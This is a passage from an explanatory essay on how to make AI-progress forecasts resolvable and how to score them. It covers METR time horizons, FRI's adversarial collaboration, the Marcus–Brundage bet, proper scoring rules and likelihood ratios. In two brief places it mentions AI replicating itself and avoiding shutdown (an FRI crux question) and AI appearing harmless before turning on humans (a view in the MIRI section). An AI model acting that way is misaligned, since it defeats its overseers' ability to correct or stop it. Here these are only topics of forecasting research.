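With σ at 1.0, December's question is still useful but no longer nearly decisive. A more realistic calculation would use a larger σ for December than for February, because errors in the growth rate accumulate. It would also account for the record moving in jumps when companies release models, while the forecasts follow smooth curves. The calculation also assumes that one of the two sides is right. If the true doubling time produced a horizon of about 50 hours in December, halfway between the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the question would on average favour neither side.

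A more practical problem is that both December forecasts are above the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks. The 89-day line reaches 16 hours in mid-April 2026, when the typical likelihood ratio is still only about 2, so it passes the limit of the February-era tasks before the question becomes very informative. Longer tasks, such as those METR added in November, may help, but a new set of tasks can also shift the starting value.

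A question that asks for a date can stay within the measurable range. For "When will METR first report a horizon of 16 hours?", the 89-day line predicts 14 April 2026 and the 207-day line predicts 18 October, if METR publishes promptly. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on 8 May, much closer to the April date. The question would have been a good one to write down in January, but now it is another fit to past data.

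### Why opponents fail to find a question

The two models are defined with different doubling times, so it is easy to find a question on which they disagree. This is harder for people with broader disagreements, because they often expect much the same things over the next few years.

The most thorough search for such questions was about the risk that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records on shorter-term questions, and eleven people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned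 participant spent 31. The opponents met for video calls every two weeks and had to summarise each other's views.

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and selected four for closer study. For each, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the risk if the answer was yes. The team then calculated how much the answer could be expected to change each person's estimate of the risk and bring opponents' estimates closer together.

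The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. By the end of the project, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Several participants attributed their change to news about AI policy.

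The individual questions failed in different ways. On AI coding, the concerned group's median was 65% and the sceptics' was 70%, so they barely disagreed. On whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, the medians were 80% and 10%, but neither answer would have changed either group's median estimate of the risk. A question has to divide the two sides and have an answer that bears on the claim they are arguing about.

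The difficulty is partly that a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The time span is also an obstacle, because the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, so questions about 2030 could cover only the beginning of the disagreement.

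*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a forum post summarising the project (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), suggests that a question able to settle most of a large disagreement is unlikely to exist, because the two sides would already disagree less if it did. That seems too pessimistic. The full study describes an imaginary pair, Alice and Bob, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and 40%. Both think AI would very probably cause extinction if it brought explosive economic growth by 2030. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so finding out would close almost the whole gap between them. The study's real participants did not share a conditional belief of this kind.

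FRI's other work on AI risk has had similar results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*) found that four months of discussion in the tournament that preceded the project, with incentives to share good arguments, did little to change either side's views. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so those questions have not shown which group forecasts better.

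Participants at a workshop in July 2025 made a similar search. They included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology" with Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. In a joint essay later published in Asterisk, members of both camps report that they spent two days looking for strong near-term disagreements and found none. Both camps expect most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, and both think AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

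Some of that agreement comes from the wording. The essay says it is "possible" that AI will saturate a list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that nobody "would be that surprised" by the failure to book flights. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it 70% could both agree with those sentences. If they had written down probabilities, they might have found more disagreements to test.

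The rest of the agreement is real, because the camps differ mainly over what a high score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of the work they imitate, so a system could beat every human on a software benchmark and still be unable to replace software engineers. AI 2027 accepts a smaller gap and treats some benchmarks as important evidence about when AI will automate AI research. Epoch AI describes the same difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects the most advanced AI to take decades. Both could forecast the same benchmark scores for next year and keep their timelines whatever the scores turned out to be.

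If two forecasters expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean for work, more benchmark questions won't separate them. They need a question about the link between scores and work, such as what share of a company's research tasks AI completes without help once it passes a given score. They could also ask when AI will book flights reliably, though the answer may take years to arrive. The AI 2027 team thinks AI will probably overcome that kind of unreliability within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. In the essay, both camps say they are still working on measures that would show early on which of their two futures is happening.

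Some people in a dispute may have no near-term forecast to offer. For example, some expect AI to look harmless until it suddenly turns on humans, so nothing that happens before then would count strongly against their view. *Hurdles of using forecasting* cites conversations held in late 2021 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI, which did not lead to a string of large bets.

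Trying to get a prediction from every theory can produce tests of side issues, as *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, notes. Even good tests don't always change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, in which about 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

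### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so the result will be clearly relevant to their argument.

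At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning, while Marcus only needs to put Brundage's chances below 91%. Readers can therefore infer a lot about Brundage's view from the stakes but little about Marcus's, and the two added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The crowd forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* is a possible rival. In January 2025 its 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance. A Brundage win would favor a 91% forecast over the crowd's by a likelihood ratio of about 5, and a loss would favor the crowd's by about 9.

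The terms are careful in some places. They rule out a completely separate system for each task, so that nobody can win with ten unrelated specialist programs. They suggest a cost limit for each task of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so that a task can count even if no company has attempted it. One task was to convert "arbitrary" proofs into a form that software can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, the task was narrowed to 20 papers that rely on existing libraries of formal mathematics, with success on all 20 required, though one number was still left "TBA".

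Other terms will be hard to apply. Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays, and make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks and there are only seven others, so he can't win unless the judges decide that AI has met at least one of these standards. The judges have broad discretion, which avoids absurd results from loose wording but makes the outcome depend partly on their taste.

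A single yes-or-no question also discards information. Seven completed tasks would settle the bet the same way as none, though seven would show much more progress. Forecasts of the number completed each year would be more useful, and Marcus has made one. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The bet stays open until the end of 2027, and the judges may take months after that to decide.

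### A checklist for a resolvable forecast

Most forecasts that can't be scored have ordinary flaws that a few lines of text could have prevented. Forecasters should settle the following points before anyone knows the result.

1. The quantity. "METR's horizon" should become "the highest point estimate of the 50% time horizon, in hours of human working time, for any publicly released model". Technical terms can be vaguer than they look. *Hurdles of using forecasting* points out that "computing operations per dollar" depends on the precision of the operations and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one or two. Even the dollars are unclear when a chip maker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips.

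2. The source. Name the page that settles the question and a substitute in case it disappears. Epoch AI's respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and the question had no answer.

3. The date. Say whether it refers to the model's release, the measurement or the publication of the result, and when the answer becomes final. A model released in December may not get a score until February. The OSWorld result in the same survey went from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had written up its analysis.

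4. The version. This covers the benchmark, the rival and the starting value. The survey's final score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, used only five of them. Its starting figure for AI companies' revenue included an August 2024 number for OpenAI, which was out of date by December, and anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate began too low.

5. The rule for missing values. METR may skip a model or report only "at least 16 hours". The sides could cancel the question, carry the last value forward, or score the probability that each gave to anything above the bound. Carrying the last value forward favours whoever expected slower growth, so they should choose before they know which case will arise.

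6. A public timestamp. Post the forecast, the rival's numbers and any code somewhere that shows the date and keeps a record of edits. Forecasters who change their minds can add a new forecast with its own date, but the original should stay up and still count.

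## Scoring single-number forecasts

Once the result is known, there are several ways to score the error in each side's forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that the right one depends on what the forecasters were asked for. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is right when they were asked for a median, and squared error is right when they were asked for a mean.

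Suppose a forecaster thinks METR's longest 50% horizon will be 20, 40 or 160 hours a year from now, with a one-in-three chance of each. Her median is 40 hours and her mean is about 73. The table gives the average error she should expect from each answer.

| Answer | Expected absolute error (hours) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (median) | 46.7 | 4,933 |
| 73.3 hours (mean) | 57.8 | 3,822 |

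A forecaster minimises her expected absolute error by reporting her median, and her expected squared error by reporting her mean. If the organisers ask for a median but score it with squared error, they penalise her for answering honestly whenever the two differ.

The median minimises expected absolute error. Raising an answer by one hour cuts the error by an hour if the outcome is higher and adds an hour if it is lower, so the expected gains and losses balance when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side. Squared error gives extra weight to large misses, so the chance of 160 hours raises the best answer.

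Gneiting calls a score *consistent* for a quantity if forecasters can never expect to do better than by reporting that quantity. With x for the forecast and y for the outcome, the consistent scores for a median are, up to a constant factor,

|g(x) − g(y)|

where g is any increasing function. Setting g(x) = x gives the absolute error. The consistent scores for a mean are

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

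where φ is any convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. Setting φ(x) = x² gives the squared error. Using a score that is not consistent for the quantity in question can lead to "grossly misguided conclusions" about who forecasts well, according to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013).

### Errors in doublings

A point forecast is normally a median, so absolute error is the natural default, but the scale still matters. Suppose one person forecasts a horizon of 4 hours, another forecasts 32, and the outcome is 16. The low forecast misses by 12 hours and the high one by 16, so the low forecast looks better. Yet the low forecast is two doublings away from the outcome and the high one is only one doubling away. The error in doublings is

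|log₂(outcome / forecast)|

For a quantity that grows by doubling, the ratio of forecast to outcome is usually a better measure of error than the difference between them, because the ratio converts directly into time. If time horizons double every seven months, a forecast of a quarter of the actual value matches the frontier fourteen months earlier, and a forecast of twice the actual value matches the frontier seven months later.

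Errors in hours also favour low forecasts. If the outcome is 16 hours, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 16 hours, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. Percentage errors have the same flaw, since a forecast of half the outcome is 50% off and a forecast of double the outcome is 100% off. In a series of forecasts scored by errors in hours, the latest questions outweigh the rest, as the latest models did in the comparison by Ge and colleagues.

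The logarithm is an increasing function, so the error in doublings is one of Gneiting's consistent scores for a median. The forecaster with a median of 40 hours should answer 40 whether the organisers count hours or doublings. With squared error, she would need to know the scale before answering, because squared error on a logarithmic scale rewards the geometric mean, about 50 hours in her case, rather than the ordinary mean. A one-to-one change of scale can change which score is fair, but it never makes fair scoring impossible, as *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) notes, citing a theorem of Gneiting's.

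Doublings don't suit every measure. Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index already behave roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, so a difference in points works. A benchmark score of 60% can't double, so percentage points are a reasonable choice unless the score is close to its floor or ceiling.

### The skill score

An error of half a doubling might be excellent for a forecast made five years ahead and poor for one made a week ahead. The skill score allows for this by comparing the error with a rival's on the same question:

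skill = 1 − (forecast's error / rival's error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that is as accurate as the rival scores 0, and a less accurate one gets a negative score. Scores can't exceed 1 but have no lower limit. If the rival is exactly right, the score is undefined.

One real example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Before METR published its result on 20 February, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted a 50% horizon of 8.7 hours. The writer had also polled Twitter followers, whose answers averaged 7.9 hours. METR's revised figure is 11 hours 59 minutes.

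The obvious rival forecasts start from the 320 minutes METR had published for Claude Opus 4.5 and double it every 207 days or every 89 days. The table adds a forecast that it stays at 320 minutes.

| Forecast | Hours | Error in doublings | Post's skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| 207-day doubling | 6.8 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Poll average | 7.9 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Forum post | 8.7 | 0.46 | n/a |
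| 89-day doubling | 9.4 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The post beat the slower trend and lost to the faster one. All five forecasts were too low, so they rank from highest to lowest, and a careless forecast of 12 hours would have beaten them all. The post's skill of −0.33 against the 89-day line also looks worse than it is, because the line's skill against the post is only 0.25.

The poll figure is an average of people's answers, which suits this score less well than a median would. A few very high answers can pull an average well above the median, so the median answer may have been further from METR's result.

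### How the post arrived at 8.7 hours

The 89-day line used nothing about Opus 4.6 except its release date. The post's forecast used the model's scores on other benchmarks, so comparing the two partly tests whether those scores help to predict a time horizon.

Ho and colleagues had found their link between capability and horizon by fitting a line on about 60% of the models in METR's data and checking it on the rest. With the horizon in minutes and C for a model's estimated capability, the line is

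horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives about 181 minutes. METR's figure at the time was 137, so the estimate was 0.4 doublings too high. The formula still did better than most single benchmarks. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the combined scale. Using scores from SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, made predictions worse than ignoring them.

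The post added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, because some recent models had few other scores, and estimated capabilities from ten tests of hard reasoning or multi-step work. It then fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon for eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the most capable because new models were expected to resemble them most.

The fit matched the latest models well, but the two new ones had few benchmark scores to feed into it. Opus 4.6 had four, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out the same day, had three. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Opus had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest test in the set, which pushed its predicted horizon far above the poll average.

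The author did not trust that prediction. AI companies choose which results to publish, and Anthropic's models had tended to fall slightly short of the fitted line while several of OpenAI's had exceeded it. The final forecasts, offered as a guess, were therefore lower and closer together, at 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. The score of 0.46 doublings reflects both statistics and judgement, so it can't show how well either would have done alone.

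METR also measured Codex, and *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists its corrected horizon as 349.5 minutes, or 5.8 hours. The post's forecast was 0.50 doublings too high, and the poll's forecast of 8.7 hours was 0.58 doublings too high. The author had predicted nearly equal horizons for Codex and Opus, but METR found that Opus's was about twice as long. The two trend lines aren't scored on this question because they forecast the longest horizon on record, and Codex did not set a record.

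On 20 February the author added an appendix with results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its scores on many benchmarks changed the tests' estimated difficulty, making ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro harder. The new fit incorrectly put Codex slightly ahead of Opus and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a clear lead at 11 hours. The author expected the true figure to be lower, because the previous Gemini's result had been 18.5% below its fitted value. In April METR reported 5 hours 50 minutes. The fitted value was 0.92 doublings too high, and lowering it by 18.5% would have reduced the error to 0.62 doublings.

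For Opus 4.6, the forecast to score is the original 8.7 hours. The revision came out on the same day as METR's result, so we can't tell from its date whether the author already knew the result.

Donahue used a similar method to forecast the time horizon of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, a month before METR reported on it. A straight line fitted to 14 models released since late 2024 gave 16.4 hours, and a quadratic curve gave 16.1. Both forecasts are consistent with METR's result of 16 hours or more, but a lower bound isn't enough to calculate their error. If the true horizon was 40 hours, both were about 1.3 doublings too low.

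A lower bound can still count against forecasts well below it. Donahue also tried six curves on a longer list of 19 models, and the curves' forecasts ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The lowest forecast was at least 1.1 doublings too low, but the highest may have been right.

### How much the measurement affects the score

The scores for Opus 4.6 depend on which of METR's figures we score the forecasts against. METR first published a figure of 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered it in March after fixing a mistake in its statistical model. It also published estimates from other reasonable analyses, including one that corrects for errors in the human task times and one that leaves out the publicly available tasks. The table gives each forecast's error in doublings.

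| Outcome | Post (8.7 hours) | Poll (7.9) | 207-day line (6.8) | 89-day line (9.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published, 14 h 30 min | 0.74 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Revised, 11 h 59 min | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Corrected for errors in human times, 7 h 38 min | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Private tasks only, 7 h 11 min | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Scored against the first published figure, the post's skill is 0.32 relative to the 207-day line and −0.18 relative to the 89-day line. This is arguably the fairest comparison, because that figure is uncorrected, like the METR values that the post and the rivals started from.

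The revised figure mixes the two scales. Donahue lists a corrected horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, while the rival forecasts start from 320. Starting from 293, the 89-day line forecasts 8.6 hours and misses by 0.47 doublings, almost exactly the same error as the post's. But this comparison unfairly favors the post, because its author would probably also have predicted a lower number from corrected data.

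The 89-day line goes from best to worst between the last two rows. METR's headline figure is still the natural choice to name in advance, but the table shows that one measurement does little to distinguish forecasts this close together. The post and the 89-day line differ by only 0.11 doublings, while METR's usual error bars extend about one doubling each way. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) said the error bars are even wider for the newest models, and the note's author had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

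### Comparing forecasters over many questions

One outcome can't show who forecasts better, so the usual remedy is to score many forecasts. An average of their skill scores is a poor summary, because a single question on which the rival was nearly perfect can ruin it. Suppose a forecaster misses by 0.5 doublings on each of three questions, and the rival misses by 1, 1 and 0.05. The forecaster's skill is 0.5 on the first two questions and −9 on the third, which averages about −2.7. Yet the rival's total error is larger. It is better to average the errors first:

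mean skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean error / rival's mean error)

This gives 0.27. The same formula gives the forum post a skill of 0.18 against its author's poll over the two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The standard way to check whether such a lead could be luck is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each question, subtract the forecaster's error from the rival's. If the two are equally accurate, these differences should average out to zero in the long run. The test statistic is

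DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where d̄ is the average difference, n is the number of questions, and V is the variance of the differences, adjusted for any correlation between forecasts that are close together in time. With many questions, chance alone pushes DM above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster beats the rival by an average of 0.2 doublings over eight questions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. Then DM is 1.4, which chance could easily produce. With the same average and spread, DM would pass 1.96 only with at least sixteen independent questions. Short series also need a stricter threshold, so a version of the test by David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold requires 2.36 for eight questions and lowers DM from 1.4 to 1.3.

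Correlation between the questions makes matters worse. If every pair of differences has correlation ρ, then n questions carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, eight questions are worth 1.8, and the DM of 1.4 should really be about 0.7. No number of such questions is ever worth more than two independent ones. Diebold and Mariano's adjustment assumes that correlation fades with time, which may not be true here, and eight outcomes are too few to estimate it well.

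Forecasts about AI are correlated for several reasons. METR tests its models on mostly the same tasks, so a flaw in the tasks or the analysis affects many results at once. The March correction, for example, lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Forecasts also overlap in time. If someone makes a one-year forecast every month, consecutive forecasts share eleven months.

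Forecasters who miss the same outcome don't provide independent evidence. Opus 4.6 exceeded the post's forecast, the poll average and both trend lines. Donahue's main fit put it at about nine hours, even though the fit included METR's result of twelve. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model specifically for long autonomous tasks. Cotra made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and wrote in February that the ones on software engineering already felt much too conservative. One unexpectedly strong model accounts for most of these misses, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

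Independent outcomes also arrive slowly. Of the five models METR added to its results page between 20 February and 8 May, only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview set a record. A Diebold–Mariano test on record time horizons is therefore unlikely to settle a dispute about the trend soon. Forecasting several unrelated measures would help more than forecasting the same one every month.

### Calibration of medians

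The size of the errors doesn't show whether a forecaster tends to guess too low or too high. To find out, keep the sign of each error, so that log₂(outcome / forecast) is positive when the outcome is above the forecast. Imagine ten forecasts with these errors in doublings:

+0.4, +0.9, −0.2, +0.3, +1.1, +0.1, −0.5, +0.6, +0.2, +0.7

Eight of the ten outcomes are above the forecaster's medians. If the medians were calibrated and the questions independent, this would be like getting eight heads in ten tosses of a coin. The chance of eight or more heads is

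(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%

If each outcome were as likely to land above its forecast as below it, like a fair coin flip, at least eight of ten would land on the same side 11% of the time. Eight outcomes above their forecasts are therefore weak evidence of a tendency to guess low. Nine would be stronger evidence, since at least nine would land on the same side only about 2% of the time.

Ten forecasts are too few to detect anything but a severe bias. If a forecaster's medians are so low that 70% of outcomes exceed them, nine or more out of ten outcomes will exceed them only about 15% of the time.

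In the invented series, the forecasts miss by an average of 0.50 doublings. Multiplying every forecast by 1.27, which adds 0.35 doublings, would have reduced the average miss to 0.38. But that correction comes from the same ten outcomes, so the forecaster should test it on new questions before relying on it.

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still useless. For example, if someone alternates between median forecasts of one second and a thousand years, half the outcomes will land above the medians. The count of outcomes above and below should therefore be reported alongside the average error, not instead of it.

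Correlation weakens this check too. When all the questions concern the same year, as in the survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, one unexpected advance can push most of the outcomes above the medians. In the extreme case, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see all ten outcomes fall above the medians in half of all years and below them in the other half. Ten questions would then provide no more evidence than one, and the 11% figure, which assumes independent outcomes, would not apply.

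## Scoring probabilities and weighing one model against another

Two people can forecast the same median with very different confidence. Suppose both give a median of 9 hours for the next record time horizon, but one is nearly sure it will be between 8 and 10, while the other would not be surprised by 3 or 27. If the result is 12 hours, both have the same error in doublings, but the result should count far more against the confident forecast. Probabilities record that difference. They also let us calculate how strongly a result favours one trend claim over another, which we can't do with errors in doublings.

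Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that probability forecasts should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A sharp forecast puts most of its probability on a narrow range. A good score has to reward both sharpness and calibration, or forecasters will sacrifice one for the other.

### Three scores

The *Brier score* is for yes-or-no questions. If p is the stated probability of a yes, and o is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, then

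Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark. Some authors also add the squared error of the probability given to "no", which doubles every score.

The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect. A 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. For a continuous quantity such as a time horizon, the score uses the probability density at the result instead of the probability.

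The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to quantities. Write F(y) for the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of y or less. For every possible threshold y, take the Brier score on the question "Will the result be y or less?", then add up the scores over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})² dy

where x is the result and the second term is 1 if x ≤ y and 0 otherwise. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with z = (x − μ)/σ, the integral works out as

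CRPS = σ · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Lower is better.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the forecast was 9.4 hours from the 89-day doubling trend and 6.8 hours from the 207-day trend, while METR's figure was 11.98 hours. If each side had given the natural logarithm of the horizon a normal distribution around its median with a standard deviation of 0.5, the faster trend would have a z of 0.49 and a CRPS of 0.16, or 0.23 doublings. The slower trend would have a z of 1.13 and a CRPS of 0.50 doublings. The CRPS of a forecast with no spread is its absolute error, which was 0.35 doublings for the faster trend and 0.82 for the slower, so both sides would have scored better here by including some uncertainty.

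The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual result, while the CRPS also gives credit for probability placed close by. Gneiting and Raftery report a disagreement over which is better. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, and he showed that any proper score with this property is essentially the log score. Atmospheric scientists have argued for rewarding closeness. The case for the log score is stronger when choosing between two trend claims, because differences in it measure evidence directly. The CRPS is easier to interpret when judging one forecaster, because it has the same units as the error.

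### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect to do better than by reporting the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If a forecaster believes the chance of a yes is q and reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

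The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q.

Without the square, forecasters would no longer do best by reporting what they believe. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome, the expected penalty would be q + (1 − 2q)p. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so they would do best by claiming to be certain.

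Gneiting and Raftery show how badly an improper score can mislead forecasters in practice. They took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs were too similar, and the real errors were about 1.55 times as large as their spread suggested. The researchers then calculated what number to multiply the spread by to get the best average score. Under four proper scores, including the log score and the CRPS, the best multiplier was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two improper scores, which simply reward probability at or near the outcome, it was 0.05 and 0.02, so a forecaster who tuned a model to either score would have claimed near certainty about the weather.

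Skill scores have a milder form of the same flaw. Gneiting and Raftery note that dividing by a rival's score generally makes a proper score improper. For the Brier score, however, the gain from dishonest reports shrinks to zero as the number of independent forecasts grows. With only a few questions, it is safer to promise to rank forecasters by average score and to calculate skill scores afterwards.

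A single Brier score also combines two abilities, calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three people forecast forty questions, half of which resolve yes. Ann says 50% every time. Ben says 80% for twenty questions and 20% for the other twenty, and sixteen of the first group and four of the second resolve yes. Cara divides the questions exactly as Ben does but says 95% and 5%.

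| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 50%. The mean Brier score is then

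calibration error − discrimination + ō(1 − ō)

where ō is the overall frequency, so the last term is 0.25 for everyone. Ann is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. Cara is overconfident but beats her easily, and she could match Ben by moving her numbers towards 50%. No such adjustment would help Ann.

### From scores to odds

Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities, or densities, that two models gave to the result x. The difference between their log scores is

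ln p₁(x) − ln p₂(x) = ln [p₁(x) / p₂(x)]

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is also the number by which a result should multiply someone's odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

So whatever their starting opinion, people can use a difference in log scores to work out how far to change it. Gneiting and Raftery trace the connection to I. J. Good, who in 1952 called the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) points out that picking the model with the better log score is the same as starting with even odds and choosing whichever model ends up more probable. Differences in Brier score or CRPS can't be interpreted this way.

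For Opus 4.6, the faster trend gave the result a density of 0.71 and the slower trend gave it 0.42. Their log scores are −0.34 and −0.87, a difference of 0.53. Since e^0.53 is about 1.7, the result favours the faster trend by 1.7 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should now give the faster trend a probability of 63%. Someone who thought the slower trend was three times as likely should raise their probability for the faster one from 25% to 36%.

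This is weak evidence, and the choice of METR's figure matters about as much as the result. The first published estimate, 14 hours 30 minutes, would give a ratio of 2.2 to 1 in favor of the faster trend. The estimate from private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes, would give 1.15 to 1 in favor of the slower trend.

The ratio also depends on the spread each side states. The table shows the ratio for the actual result and for a hypothetical result of 40 hours.

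| Faster trend's σ | Slower trend's σ | Result of 11.98 hours | Result of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 to 1 for faster | 8.0 to 1 for faster |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 to 1 for faster | 6.9 to 1 for slower |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 to 1 for slower | 93 to 1 for faster |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 to 1 for faster | 1.7 to 1 for faster |

With a spread of 1.0 against the slower trend's 0.5, the faster trend would have lost slightly in February, even though its median was closer, because it would have spread its probability too thinly. For a result of 40 hours, a wide spread would have helped the score far more than a good median. Each row therefore tests a growth rate together with a claim about uncertainty, and a person who reports only that "the faster trend won" leaves out the claim about uncertainty.

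### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

Yes-or-no questions work the same way, and a well-known pair of forecasts shows that a single question may settle little. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They found one question on which their probabilities differed: whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, would reach gold-medal level in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the forecasts as 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano warned that Yudkowsky would have to name a higher figure in advance to earn more credit. Yudkowsky did not name one, so Christiano treated his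 forecast as exactly 16%.

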